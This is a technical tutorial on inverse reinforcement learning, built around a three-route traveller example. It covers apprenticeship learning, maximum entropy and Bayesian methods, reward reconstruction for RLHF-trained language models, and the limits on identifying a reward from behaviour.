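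Suppose the traveller always takes route A and the learner starts with route B. The first weights are (2.71, −1, −0.17). Route A is best under these weights, so the algorithm stops with a perfect match, even though the weights reward walking and slightly penalise arrival. If the mud then dries out, B becomes the better route, but the weights still favour A, just as a copied policy would. Russell's argument that rewards transfer better than policies doesn't apply to weights that only reproduce behaviour in the original environment.

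### Abbeel and Ng's experiments

In experiments, the algorithm needed far fewer iterations than the bound allows. Abbeel and Ng used a 128 × 128 grid divided into 64 square regions, each with its own feature, and about a tenth of the regions had a reward. Moves failed 30 per cent of the time and sent the agent in a random direction. With μ_E known exactly, both versions closed most of the distance to it within 30 iterations, and the projection version was slightly faster.

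They then estimated μ_E from samples and compared the learner with simpler imitators. One imitator copied the demonstrator's action in states where it had seen the demonstrator act, and acted at random elsewhere. Two others learned one rule for each region, either taking the demonstrator's most frequent action there or choosing actions with the observed frequencies. The IRL learner came close to the demonstrator's performance after a few trajectories. The first imitator needed many more, and the region-based imitators never came that close because their policies were too simple. The IRL learner needed even fewer trajectories when it was told which regions had rewards, but not how large the rewards were.

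This comparison favours IRL in that the true reward was exactly a weighted sum of the features, so 64 numbers described the whole task. The copier had to learn about each of more than 16,000 squares separately.

In the driving simulator, the researchers ran 30 iterations for each of the five driving styles and picked a policy by inspection. The table gives the collision entry of μ for the demonstrator and the learned policy, and the weights that produced the policy. μ is scaled so that its entries are roughly shares of driving time.

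| Style | Collisions, demonstrator | Collisions, learned | Collision weight | Right-lane weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nice | 0.0000 | 0.0001 | −0.077 | 0.032 |
| Nasty | 0.1167 | 0.1332 | 0.234 | 0.058 |
| Right lane, nice | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | −0.106 | 0.093 |
| Right lane, nasty | 0.0600 | 0.0569 | 0.108 | 0.059 |
| Middle lane | 0.0600 | 0.0542 | 0.009 | −0.510 |

Abbeel and Ng observe that the weights generally make intuitive sense, although their theory doesn't guarantee this. The collision weight has a sign that fits each of the first four styles, and it is nearly zero for the driver who ignored other cars. Other weights are harder to interpret. For the nasty right-lane style, the weight is −0.049 for the left lane and almost exactly zero for driving off the road on the left. The demonstrator did neither, so the data gave no basis for ranking them. These styles had no true reward,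 and the only test of success was whether the driving looked similar to the demonstrator's.

### The projection method as a Frank–Wolfe method

The Frank–Wolfe method, also called the conditional gradient method, dates from 1956 and minimises a smooth convex function over a convex set. At each step it replaces the function with a linear approximation, finds the point of the set that minimises this approximation, and moves part of the way towards that point. Zahavy and colleagues show that Abbeel and Ng's projection method is an instance of the Frank–Wolfe method.

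Here the set consists of the feature expectations of all mixtures of policies, and the function is half the squared distance to the demonstrator's feature expectations, ½‖μ − μ_E‖². Its gradient at the current mixture μ̄ is μ̄ − μ_E, so minimising the straight-line approximation means maximising (μ_E − μ̄)·μ, which is the same as finding the best policy for weights μ_E − μ̄. The corners of the set correspond to deterministic policies. There are |A|^|S| of these, too many to list, but an MDP solver finds the right one without listing the others.

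Standard results for Frank–Wolfe then give a bound proportional to 1/ε², without the logarithm in Abbeel and Ng's bound. They also explain the slow progress in the three-route example. Frank–Wolfe is fast when its target lies well inside the set, but a demonstrator who is optimal for some reward is usually on the boundary. In the example, the mixture of A and B lies on the edge between them. The method therefore zigzags between corners, and the weight on earlier choices, such as route C, shrinks only gradually.

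Zahavy and colleagues add "away steps", which can directly reduce a poor policy's share of the mixture. The number of iterations then grows only with log(1/ε), so each extra digit of accuracy takes about the same number of iterations. The constants still depend on the features and γ. In their experiments, the modified method also converged faster than the original. Imitating the demonstrator therefore takes less computation, but the method doesn't determine the reward any more precisely.

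### Outperforming the demonstrator

A learner that matches a poor demonstrator's feature expectations performs as poorly as the demonstrator. In *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, Syed and Schapire avoid this by using the fact that the designer often knows which features are good and which are bad.

If a feature is bad, the designer reverses its sign, so that all the true weights are zero or positive. Scaling them to sum to 1 doesn't change which policy is best. The learner then chooses a mixture of policies ψ to achieve

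v* = max_ψ min_w w·(μ(ψ) − μ_E)

where w ranges over all weights of this kind. This is a zero-sum game, in which one player picks a policy and an opponent picks the reward least favourable to it. The value v* can't be negative, because the learner could always do what the demonstrator does. When v* is positive, the learner beats the demonstrator by at least v* under every reward with the right signs.

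Suppose the traveller takes route C. Abbeel and Ng's learner would match it, for a return of 2.6. In the game, the learner knows that road and mud are bad and the goal is good. Route B has less road than C and a higher goal entry, but slightly more discounted mud (1 against 0.9), so a reward that counted only mud would favour C over B. Taking A 16 per cent of the time and B the rest beats C on all three features, with mud at 0.84, road at 0.44 and the goal entry at 0.87, compared with C's 0.81. Under the true weights, this mixture returns 4.09, well above the demonstrator's 2.6 but below the 4.58 from always taking A.

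The gain comes entirely from knowing the signs. A designer who is unsure of them can include each feature twice, once positive and once negative, but then any difference from the demonstrator counts against the learner under some reward, and v* is zero. Knowing the signs doesn't always help. If the traveller takes route A, no mixture has less road without also having more mud, so the learner can only match A. A wrong sign is dangerous because it may lead the learner away from a good demonstration.

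To solve the game, Syed and Schapire start with equal weights and repeatedly find the best policy for the current weights. After each round, the algorithm lowers the weight of any feature on which the new policy beats the demonstrator and raises the weight of any on which it falls short:

wᵢ ← wᵢ · β^(μᵢ(π) − μ_E,ᵢ)

with β a little below 1, followed by rescaling so that the weights sum to 1. The final policy is an equal mixture of the policies from every round. The required number of rounds grows with ln k, compared with k ln k in Abbeel and Ng's bound, which makes a large difference when there are many features. The method also works with no demonstrator at all. Setting μ_E to zero gives the policy with the best worst-case return.

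### The cost of solving an MDP at every step

All these iterative methods solve a complete reinforcement learning problem for each new set of weights, most of which are intermediate guesses. Each solution takes moments on a small grid but may require long training for a robot. In *Quantum Algorithm for Apprenticeship Learning*, Ambainis and Lim (2025) analyse a version of Abbeel and Ng's algorithm that uses an approximate solver. Their bound on the number of iterations holds only if the solver's error is smaller than ε², so a target of ε = 0.1 requires each policy to be within 0.01 of optimal.

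Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008), in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*, remove the loop when the transition probabilities are known and the state space is small enough. They work with the policy's occupancy measure, written x(s, a). Any x that satisfies

Σₐ x(s, a) = d₀(s) + γ Σₛ′,ₐ′ x(s′, a′)P(s | s′, a′), with x(s, a) ≥ 0

belongs to some policy, where d₀(s) is the probability of starting in s. The condition says that the discounted visits to a state must equal the chance of starting there plus the discounted arrivals from elsewhere. Feature expectations are linear in x, so a single linear programme can maximise the learner's smallest lead over the demonstrator on any feature. The policy takes action a in state s with probability x(s, a)/Σₐ′ x(s, a′). In their tests this was up to 100 times faster than the iterative version. It also produces one ordinary policy instead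 of a mixture of many, and the same formula converts Abbeel and Ng's mixtures.

### Demonstrators who make mistakes

The Gradient's *Learning from humans* notes that Ng and Russell highlighted suboptimal behaviour as an important problem for later research. Requiring exact optimality works badly for such behaviour. If the traveller takes route A a hundred times and route B once, both routes have to be optimal, so the single trip along B counts as much as the hundred along A. With the other weights known, the mud weight must then be exactly −4.42. If the traveller also takes C once, the only weights that make all three routes optimal are multiples of (1, 1, 10), which give every route the same return and leave the traveller with no preference.

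Zhu and colleagues describe the same failure in behavioural experiments, where an animal pursues one subgoal after another. Its actions conflict if we attribute them all to a single reward, and the programme tends to return R = 0. Zhu and colleagues split the trajectory where the subgoal changes and fit a separate reward to each part. This works if the agent is consistent within each part and the observer can find the changes.

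Abbeel and Ng's method avoids this failure because it averages the trips instead of requiring each to be optimal, but the average includes the mistakes. If the traveller takes B one day in four, a learner that matches the traveller will do the same and get an average return of 4.44, whereas always taking A would give 4.58. To disregard the occasional bad choice, an observer needs a model in which mistakes are possible but less likely the more they reduce the return.

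## Treating demonstrations as noisy choices

The noisily rational model allows for a demonstrator's mistakes. For a choice among routes τ with returns G(τ), it gives each route the probability

P(τ) = exp(αG(τ)) / Σ_τ′ exp(αG(τ′))

where α is zero or more and measures how reliably the demonstrator picks the best option. With the traveller's true weights and γ = 0.9, the three routes have these probabilities:

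| α | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.59 | 0.33 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.24 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.997 | 0.003 | 0.000 |

Each extra unit of return multiplies a route's probability by e^α. At α = 1, route A's return is 0.58 higher than route B's, so A is about 1.8 times as likely as B. McFadden's 1973 model of one-off choices has the same form.

The likelihood of a reward function is the probability of the observed behaviour under that function. With a likelihood, imperfect demonstrations no longer contradict the model. For the traveller who takes A a hundred times and B once, exact optimality required a mud weight of −4.42, which makes the two routes equally good. In the noisy model with α = 1 and the other weights known, the mud weight with the highest likelihood is about −9.3, because a traveller who chooses A so consistently must find B much worse.

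The likelihood also distinguishes between rewards that fit the demonstrations equally well under exact optimality. A reward of zero makes every route optimal, but under the noisy-choice model the traveller would then take each route a third of the time, so a hundred trips along A would be very unlikely.

The same 101 trips also fit the true mud weight of −5 with an α of about 8. The formula depends only on the product of α and the weights, so doubling every weight has the same effect as doubling α. Observers often set α to 1, and the overall size of the weights then reflects both how consistent the demonstrator is and how much they care.

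### Deriving the model from matched features

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reached the same formula without first assuming anything about mistakes. They kept Abbeel and Ng's aim of matching the demonstrator's feature expectations. Many ways of assigning probabilities to routes would match them equally well, so they asked which one to choose.

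For example, suppose a second road runs parallel to route A and has exactly the same features. Matching the features determines how often the traveller uses the two roads in total, but not how the trips divide between them. The data contain no evidence that the traveller prefers either road, and only an even split avoids implying a preference.

The principle of maximum entropy generalises this. Entropy,

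H(P) = −Σ_τ P(τ) log P(τ)

measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. Ziebart and colleagues choose the distribution with the highest entropy among those that satisfy

Σ_τ P(τ)μ(τ) = μ̂ and Σ_τ P(τ) = 1

where μ̂ is the demonstrator's average feature vector. In a deterministic world, where the actions alone decide the route, we can solve this with Lagrange multipliers. Attach a vector of multipliers w to the first condition and a single multiplier λ to the second. Setting the derivative with respect to P(τ) to zero gives

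−log P(τ) − 1 + w·μ(τ) + λ = 0

and therefore

P(τ) = exp(w·μ(τ)) / Z(w), with Z(w) = Σ_τ exp(w·μ(τ))

The multipliers serve as reward weights. Since w·μ(τ) is the return, this is the noisily rational model with α = 1. Ziebart and colleagues sum features without discounting, but the derivation is the same for discounted sums.

The model handles near-duplicate options poorly. If the parallel road opens, each copy of A gets a probability of 0.37 at the true weights, so the share of trips on the long roads rises from 59 to 74 per cent. A real traveller who sees the two roads as interchangeable would probably not change their habits that much.

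### Learning the weights

The average log-likelihood of the observed trips is

L(w) = w·μ̂ − log Z(w)

The derivative of log Z(w) is the average feature vector under the model, so the gradient of L is

∇L(w) = μ̂ − Σ_τ P(τ)μ(τ)

or observed feature sums minus expected ones. If the demonstrator collects more of a feature than the current weights predict, its weight goes up, and if less, it goes down. The gradient is zero when the features match, so maximising the likelihood and matching features lead to the same weights. L is also concave, which means that an algorithm that keeps climbing can't get stuck on a lower peak.

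Suppose the current estimate happens to equal the true weights, (−1, −5, 10), and the observer sees one trip along route A.

| | Road | Mud | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed (route A) | 2.71 | 0 | 0.729 |
| Expected under the model | 1.68 | 0.40 | 0.792 |
| Gradient | 1.03 | −0.40 | −0.06 |

The update raises the road weight, lowers the mud weight and slightly lowers the goal weight. The goal weight falls even though the traveller reached the goal, because route A gets there late, so its discounted goal entry is below the average for the three routes. A step of 0.1 times the gradient raises A's probability from 0.59 to 0.66.

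One trip has moved the estimate away from the truth, as a single noisy observation often will. If the traveller then takes A, B and C in the proportions 0.59, 0.33 and 0.08, the gradients cancel out at the true weights. If the traveller only ever takes A, no finite weights make that choice certain, so the gradients never cancel and the weights grow without limit. A common remedy is to penalise large weights. Ziebart and colleagues cite a result that penalising the sum of absolute weights is equivalent to requiring the features to match only approximately, which makes sense when μ̂ comes from a small sample.

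With three routes we can add up Z directly, but the number of routes in a real network grows exponentially with their length. Ziebart and colleagues avoid listing them by working backwards from the destination. At each state they add up the exponentiated rewards of every route from there to the destination, which gives the probability of each action. A forward pass from the start then gives the expected number of visits to each state. Multiplying each state's features by its expected visits and adding the results gives the expected feature sums.

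### Predicting taxi routes

Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on more than 300,000 road segments around Pittsburgh. GPS records from 25 taxi drivers over 12 weeks gave about 13,000 trips, of which they discarded roughly 30 per cent as too short, too circular or too noisy. They learned weights for 22 features from a fifth of the remaining trips, then tried to predict the routes of the other 7,403 from their start and end points. The features covered the type of road, its speed, the number of lanes and the kinds of turn.

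| Method | Distance shared with the real route | Trips matched over at least 90% of their distance |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Noisy choice at each junction | 77.3% | 50.4% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

On average, the maximum entropy model also gave the drivers' routes about 2.9 times the probability that the junction-by-junction model did. All these differences were statistically significant. The gain over predicting the fastest route was about six percentage points of distance, so most of what the drivers did was predictable without learning their preferences. The test couldn't measure how accurate the learned weights were, because nobody knew the drivers' real ones.

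### Choosing one step at a time

The formula for whole routes doesn't carry over to a world with chance events, because it treats luck as something the agent can choose. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, corrected this by counting only the randomness in the agent's actions, given what the agent knows when it takes each one. With discounting, the causal entropy of a policy is

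E[ −Σₜ γᵗ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ]

As before, the observer maximises this while matching the demonstrator's discounted feature sums, and the multipliers on the features become reward weights. To find the policy for given weights, consider a single state in which each action has a known value Q(a). The policy there must maximise

Σₐ π(a)(Q(a) − log π(a))

The solution is π(a) = exp(Q(a) − V), where V = log Σₐ exp Q(a) makes the probabilities sum to 1. Substituting this back shows that V is also the highest value the expression can reach, so V is the value to pass back to the previous step. Repeating the argument backwards in time gives the soft Bellman equations:

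Q_soft(s, a) = R(s) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) V_soft(s′)

V_soft(s) = log Σₐ exp Q_soft(s, a)

π(a | s) = exp(Q_soft(s, a) − V_soft(s))

These are the ordinary Bellman equations with the maximum over actions replaced by the logarithm of a sum of exponentials, a "soft" maximum that is never below the true one. The learning algorithm solves the equations for the current weights, computes the policy's expected feature sums, and changes the weights by the observed sums minus the expected sums.

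Suppose routes A and C share their first stretch of road and then fork. At the fork, continuing along the road (route A) is worth 6.2 and entering the mud (route C) is worth 4, so the traveller stays on the road with probability 0.90. The soft value of having both options is 6.31, which makes the first stretch of road worth −1 + 0.9 × 6.31 = 4.67. Route B is worth 4.0, so at the start the traveller picks the road with probability 0.66. The overall probabilities are 0.60 for A, 0.34 for B and 0.07 for C.

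These numbers differ slightly from 0.59, 0.33 and 0.08 because of discounting. A's lead over C is 1.98 at the start but 2.2 at the fork, so a traveller who has already reached the fork is less likely to make the mistake. Without discounting, the two models agree exactly in a deterministic world. Gleave and Toyer show that with γ below 1, matching discounted features corresponds to maximising a "discounted likelihood", which raises the probability of the action at time t to the power γᵗ. Later actions therefore count for less as evidence, and the result is no longer a true probability of the data.

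Ziebart and colleagues also prove that, among predictors based only on the feature averages and the world's dynamics, the causal entropy solution has the smallest worst-case error, measured by the logarithm of the probability it gives to what happens. This is a reason to use it even when a demonstrator's mistakes don't follow the exponential formula.

They used a simulated helicopter to test how well the method handles mistakes in demonstrations. The demonstrations were five attempts to hover, each 100 time steps long, with noise added to an optimal controller's actions. No cost function made these flights optimal, and a maximum-margin method learned a controller that performed poorly. The causal entropy method learned a cost function whose optimal controller performed better than the demonstrations.

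In the three-route example, a traveller who chooses routes by the noisy model with the true weights averages a return of 4.23, while a learner who infers the weights and then takes the best route gets 4.58.

### A probability for every reward

Maximising the likelihood produces a single set of weights, with no indication of how many others would have done nearly as well. The Bayesian approach gives a probability to every possible reward, and the first to apply it to IRL, in 2007, were Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The observer starts with a prior distribution P(R), which expresses what rewards seem plausible beforehand, and updates it with Bayes' theorem:

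P(R | demonstrations) ∝ P(R) · Πᵢ P(aᵢ | sᵢ, R)

Their likelihood applies the noisily rational model to each action separately:

P(a | s, R) = exp(αQ*(s, a)) / Σₐ′ exp(αQ*(s, a′))

Here Q* is the optimal action value from the Bellman equation, computed for the reward R.

To illustrate the update, we treat the choice of route as one decision and set α to 1. We assume the observer knows everything except the mud weight, which is equally likely to be −2, −5 or −8.

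| Mud weight | Chance of taking A | Probability after one trip along A | Probability after three trips along A and one along B |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.07 | 4% | 0.3% |
| −5 | 0.59 | 36% | 73% |
| −8 | 0.96 | 59% | 26% |

One trip along A favours the strongest dislike of mud, which makes A almost certain. The single trip along B is strong evidence against such a strong dislike, since a traveller with a mud weight of −8 would take B less than 3 per cent of the time. The occasional mistake is useful evidence because it shows how close the decision was.

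To act on this distribution, the observer can choose the policy that is optimal for the average reward. Ramachandran and Amir prove that this policy has the smallest expected loss, because any fixed policy's value is linear in the reward. After the four trips, the average mud weight is −5.78, so route B has an expected return of 9 − 5.78 = 3.22, and route A is the better choice at 4.58.

The prior plays the role that penalties and limits played in earlier methods. A Laplacian prior, which is sharply peaked at zero, suits tasks where most states probably have no reward. For a task with a few goals, Ramachandran and Amir suggest a prior that puts most of its weight on very high and very low rewards. They also show that when the demonstrator's policy is optimal and the observer knows all of it, Ng and Russell's linear programme returns the single most probable reward under a Laplacian prior.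 They prefer the average, because the distribution often has several peaks and the highest one may not be representative.

Modelling each action separately has a cost, which Ziebart and colleagues illustrate with three equally good routes across town. Two of them share their first turn, while the third starts in a different direction. Ramachandran and Amir's likelihood gives the two first turns equal probability, so the third route gets 50 per cent and the others 25 per cent each. On the way back, where the routes branch differently, the percentages change as well. The soft Bellman equations avoid this when there is no discounting, because a junction's soft value rises with the number of good routes beyond it. For the traveller the effect is small:

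| Model | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole routes (maximum entropy) | 0.59 | 0.33 | 0.08 |
| Each step, soft values (causal entropy) | 0.60 | 0.34 | 0.07 |
| Each step, optimal values (Bayesian IRL) | 0.58 | 0.36 | 0.06 |

### Computing the posterior

There is usually no formula for the updated distribution, called the posterior, so Ramachandran and Amir draw samples from it. Their algorithm, PolicyWalk, takes a random walk through a grid of possible rewards. At each step it

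1. picks a neighbouring reward at random;
2. checks whether the current optimal policy is still optimal for that reward, and repairs it if not;
3. moves there for certain if the new reward is more probable, and otherwise with a probability equal to the ratio of the two.

After enough steps, the walk visits each reward in proportion to its posterior probability. The repair in the second step is usually minor, because neighbouring rewards tend to have similar optimal policies. In tests on random MDPs with 10 to 1,000 states, the demonstrations came from an agent that had not finished learning and one that planned only a limited number of steps ahead. The posterior average was closer to the true reward than Ng and Russell's estimate, and the resulting policies lost less value.

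Even so, solving and re-solving MDPs limited the method to small problems. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reverses the direction of the calculation. Finding Q* from a reward requires planning, but finding the reward from Q* takes one line:

R(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) maxₐ′ Q*(s′, a′)

Its algorithm, ValueWalk, therefore samples sets of Q-values and computes the reward each set implies. ValueWalk was faster than PolicyWalk and also worked with continuous states.

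*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) uses the same equation but replaces sampling with variational inference, which fits a simpler distribution to the posterior. A neural network outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each Q-value, and a description of the state and action that determines how strongly different Q-values are correlated. The network is trained to make the demonstrator's actions probable while keeping the implied rewards close to the prior.

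To check the uncertainty estimates, they generated 100 random 8 × 8 grids with five short demonstrations each. A 90 per cent interval should contain the true reward 90 per cent of the time.

| Method | True reward inside the 90% interval | Policy score (0 = random, 100 = optimal) |
|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk (sampling) | 88.8% | 75.4 |
| Q-based variational IRL | 90.1% | 70.8 |
| AVRIL (earlier variational method) | 52.1% | −22.2 |

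AVRIL was overconfident because it attaches its rewards to a single estimate of the Q-values. The new method was also the first Bayesian IRL method to learn Atari games from raw pixels. With 20 demonstrations, it scored 19.7 on Pong and 701 on Space Invaders, while a strong imitation method that gives no measure of uncertainty scored 20.0 and 740. Good uncertainty estimates also help an observer decide which demonstrations to ask for next. In a lunar landing simulator, the algorithm learned considerably faster when it chose the starting points of new demonstrations than when they were random.

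In the grid tests, the simulated experts made mistakes according to the same formula and value of α that the methods assumed. The 90 per cent figure therefore shows that the approximation is accurate when the model of the demonstrator is correct. If a person's mistakes follow a different pattern, their true reward could easily fall outside the interval.

### Neural networks and adversarial training

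The likelihood also works with rewards that aren't linear in hand-picked features. *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2015) replaces w·φ(s) with a neural network, and the gradient is still an observed quantity minus an expected one. Computing the expected part requires solving the soft Bellman equations, and Gleave and Toyer describe two ways to avoid this in large problems. Guided cost learning samples trajectories from a policy that it keeps improving, and reweights them to estimate the expected part. Adversarial IRL trains a classifier to distinguish the demonstrator's actions from the learner's, trains the learner to make them indistinguishable, and reads a reward from the classifier. In theory this can recover a state-only reward up to a constant, but only if the world is deterministic, its states are connected in a particular way and training finds the global optimum.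 Good performance is weak evidence that an algorithm has recovered the reward, because it could perform well having learned almost nothing about the demonstrator. Gleave and Toyer cite a simulated hopping robot that learned to move competently from a fixed positive reward for every step before it fell.

### Reconstructing a language model's training reward

An inferred reward is hard to check against a person's real preferences. Checking is easier with a language model, because its developers choose the training objective. Many developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a reward model on people's judgements and then adjusts the language model so that its outputs score higher on the reward model.

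Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, set up a case where they knew the reward. They trained two small Pythia language models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, using a reward that increased as a classifier judged the text less toxic. They then tried to reconstruct the reward from the models' outputs. Their method, which descended from the maximum-margin approach, learned a linear function of the language model's internal representation of a text. It required non-toxic outputs from the trained model to score higher than toxic outputs from the original model, and penalised mistakes more heavily when they favoured toxic text.

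On 500 test sentences, half of them toxic, the reconstructed reward sorted toxic from non-toxic text with 84 per cent accuracy for the smaller model and 89 per cent for the larger. When the original RLHF had gone badly, accuracy for the smaller model fell to about 50 per cent, no better than guessing. Joselowitz and colleagues then used the reconstructed rewards to train the original models again. The table shows how often the models produced toxic text in response to a standard set of prompts.

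| Model | Before RLHF | After RLHF with the original reward | After RLHF with the reconstructed reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million parameters | 12.4% | 6.7% | 6.2% |
| 410 million parameters | 23.7% | 22.2% | 22.3% |

The reconstructed rewards were thus about as useful for training as the original. The accuracy figures are harder to interpret, because the method learned from pairs in which one text was toxic and the other was not. An ordinary toxicity classifier trained on the same pairs might have done as well without revealing anything about the language model's objective. The reconstructed rewards also sorted the sentences slightly better than the original reward did, whereas an exact reconstruction would have made the same errors. The drop to 50 per cent after poor RLHF is better evidence that the result depends on what the language model learned.

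A smaller experiment compared the two rewards more directly. The model completed sentences with a toxic or non-toxic adjective, and the rank correlation between the original and reconstructed rewards was 0.40, where 1 would mean the same order. In the main experiment, Joselowitz and colleagues also saved the reconstructed reward at 60 points during its training. Eight of these versions performed similarly well but scored texts differently. Some gave large penalties for toxic text, and others gave large bonuses for harmless text. They consider this variety useful because a developer can choose the version that suits a task, but it is a problem for an auditor who wants to know which reward the model was trained on.

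The test was also much easier than auditing a model for an unknown objective. The researchers knew to look for toxicity and had examples of both toxic and non-toxic text. An auditor would have neither that knowledge nor such examples, and would be examining a much larger model trained for many purposes.

### Fine-tuning as reward inference

Before RLHF, developers usually train a language model to reproduce good example answers, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Beyond Imitation* (Li, Vu and colleagues, 2025) proves that this step, called supervised fine-tuning, is equivalent to a form of IRL.

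They treat writing as an MDP in which the state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and there is no chance and no discounting. A language model's token probabilities can always be written as π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)), as in the soft Bellman equations. An existing IRL method called IQ-Learn searches for the Q that maximises

E[ Σₜ (Q(sₜ, aₜ) − V(sₜ₊₁)) ] − E[ V(s₀) ]

over the example answers. We can rewrite each term of the sum as (Q(sₜ, aₜ) − V(sₜ)) + (V(sₜ) − V(sₜ₊₁)). The first bracket is log π(aₜ | sₜ). The second brackets cancel along the answer and leave only V(s₀), since the value after the last token is zero, and the final term of the objective removes V(s₀). What remains is

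E[ Σₜ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ]

which is exactly what supervised fine-tuning maximises.

It follows that log π(a | s) equals a reward for each token plus a potential-shaping term. Using it directly as a reward favours short answers, because every extra token adds a negative number. Li and colleagues therefore subtract the log-probability that the same model gave the token halfway through fine-tuning. A token's reward is then high if the second half of training made it more likely. In one example, they changed a multiplier in a correct calculation from 1.2 to 2.2. The wrong digit got a low reward, while most of the other tokens kept similar rewards.

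They used these rewards for further reinforcement learning on four base models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, with the same 100,000 prompts as the fine-tuning. OpenAI's GPT-4o then compared the new models' answers with those of the fine-tuned models on three sets of test prompts. The new models won 55 to 67 per cent of the comparisons, counting a tie as half a win. Their scores on a separate test, marked from 1 to 10, rose by 0.2 to 0.5. Without the halfway model as a baseline, the win rate was 40 to 51 per cent, so the extra training generally made the answers worse.

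The win rates show that fine-tuning leaves information in a model that further training can exploit, but not that the token rewards match what the writers of the example answers valued. Nobody knew a true reward for these examples, some of which came from other language models. The equivalence doesn't show a match either, because it holds whatever the examples contain. If we set the reward for each token to log π(a | s), the soft Bellman equations give V = 0 in every state and return π as the policy. Any language model is therefore noisily rational for a reward made from its own probabilities, however good or bad its answers are.

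## What behaviour cannot settle about the reward

Many different rewards can explain a demonstrator's behaviour equally well. A reward made from a language model's own probabilities, for example, is only one of many that fit its output. Even with unlimited data and a correct model of how the demonstrator chooses, an observer can only narrow the reward down to a set. If that model is wrong, the set may not include the true reward.

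### Changes to the reward that leave behaviour the same

The simplest change is to add a constant c to the reward at every step. If every run lasts forever, this raises the value of every policy by c/(1 − γ), so the best policy stays the best. It also stays the best if all runs are equally long, but it may not if their lengths differ. The three routes differ in length, and subtracting 1 from the reward in every state up to and including the goal lowers the value of route A by 3.44 but that of route B by only 1.9. Route B then becomes the best, at 2.1 against 1.14 for route A.

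Multiplying every reward by a positive number also leaves the optimal policy unchanged. For a noisily rational demonstrator, a matching change in α cancels the effect of the multiplication on behaviour.

Most of the terms γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) that potential shaping adds to the reward cancel out along a trajectory. Over a run of T moves, they come to

Σₜ γᵗ(γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)) = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

because each potential in between enters once with a plus sign, on arrival, and once with a minus sign, on departure. If Φ is zero where the run ends, only −Φ(s₀) remains, and every run from the same starting point changes by the same amount.

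Suppose Φ is 10 at the goal and 0 everywhere else, including after the episode ends. The reward for the last move before the goal then rises by 0.9 × 10 = 9, and the reward at the goal falls by 10.

| Route | Original rewards | Shaped rewards | Return under either |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1, −1, −1, 10 | −1, −1, 8, 0 | 4.58 |
| B | −5, 10 | 4, 0 | 4.0 |
| C | −1, −5, 10 | −1, 4, 0 | 2.6 |

Under the shaped reward, the traveller enjoys the last stretch of every route, even when it runs through mud, and doesn't care about arriving. No record of the traveller's route choices could rule out this reward.

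Andrew Ng and colleagues introduced potential shaping in their 1999 paper *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. They proved that, without further knowledge of the MDP, any change to the reward other than positive scaling and shaping may lead to a worse policy. An observer who watches an optimal demonstrator in one known environment can rule out even fewer reward functions, because lowering the reward for an action the demonstrator never takes doesn't change its behaviour.

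Building the reward from a few features removes most of this freedom. Three weights can't give the last stretch of road a different reward from the first. But at γ = 0.9 we can still add any multiple of (1, 1, 10) to the traveller's weights without changing the predicted choices, because (1, 1, 10) gives every route the same total discounted reward, 10, however long the route is. Subtracting (1, 1, 10) from the true weights, (−1, −5, 10), gives (−2, −6, 0), which predicts the same choices but gives no reward for arriving.

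### The rewards that fit a noisy demonstrator

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, found every reward that fits a demonstrator who follows the soft Bellman equations. Suppose the observer knows the policy π, the transition probabilities and γ, and α is 1. Pick any number v(s) for each state and set

R(s, a) = log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

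The soft action value is then log π(a | s) + v(s). If we exponentiate this, sum over actions and take the logarithm, we get v(s) again, because the probabilities sum to 1. So v is the soft value function and π is the resulting policy. Each choice of v gives a different reward, and no other rewards produce π.

With n states and k actions, the reward consists of nk numbers. The policy has only n(k − 1) independent probabilities, because the last probability in each state follows from the others. The policy therefore leaves n numbers in the reward undetermined, one for each state.

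A choice depends on both immediate and later rewards. At the fork between routes A and C, the traveller stays on the road with probability 0.90, which implies that the road is worth 2.2 more overall than the mud. The mud is 4 worse at that step, but it brings the goal one step closer, which is worth 1.8. The observer can infer only the difference between these two values, not the values themselves.

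An optimal demonstrator would reveal less, because always taking the road shows that it is better but not by how much. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) work out what different kinds of evidence leave undetermined about the reward, even when the evidence is unlimited.

| Evidence | What remains open |
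|---|---|
| An optimal demonstrator's choices in every state | Potential shaping, the overall scale, and how much worse the rejected actions are |
| An optimal demonstrator's trajectories | All of this, and most of the reward in states the demonstrator never enters |
| A noisily rational demonstrator's choices in every state, with α known | Potential shaping |
| A noisily rational demonstrator's trajectories, with α known | Potential shaping, and rewards that no run can reach |

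If the reward can depend on where an action leads, all four kinds of evidence also leave open how the reward varies among an action's possible results. Exact scores for whole runs would further narrow the set of possible rewards.

### Two discount factors or two environments

Cao and colleagues show that a second set of observations can remove most of the ambiguity. Suppose two demonstrators have the same reward but different discount factors, or face different transition probabilities. The formula above then gives two expressions for one reward, which must be equal:

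log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′) = log π̃(a | s) + ṽ(s) − γ̃ Σₛ′ P̃(s′ | s, a) ṽ(s′)

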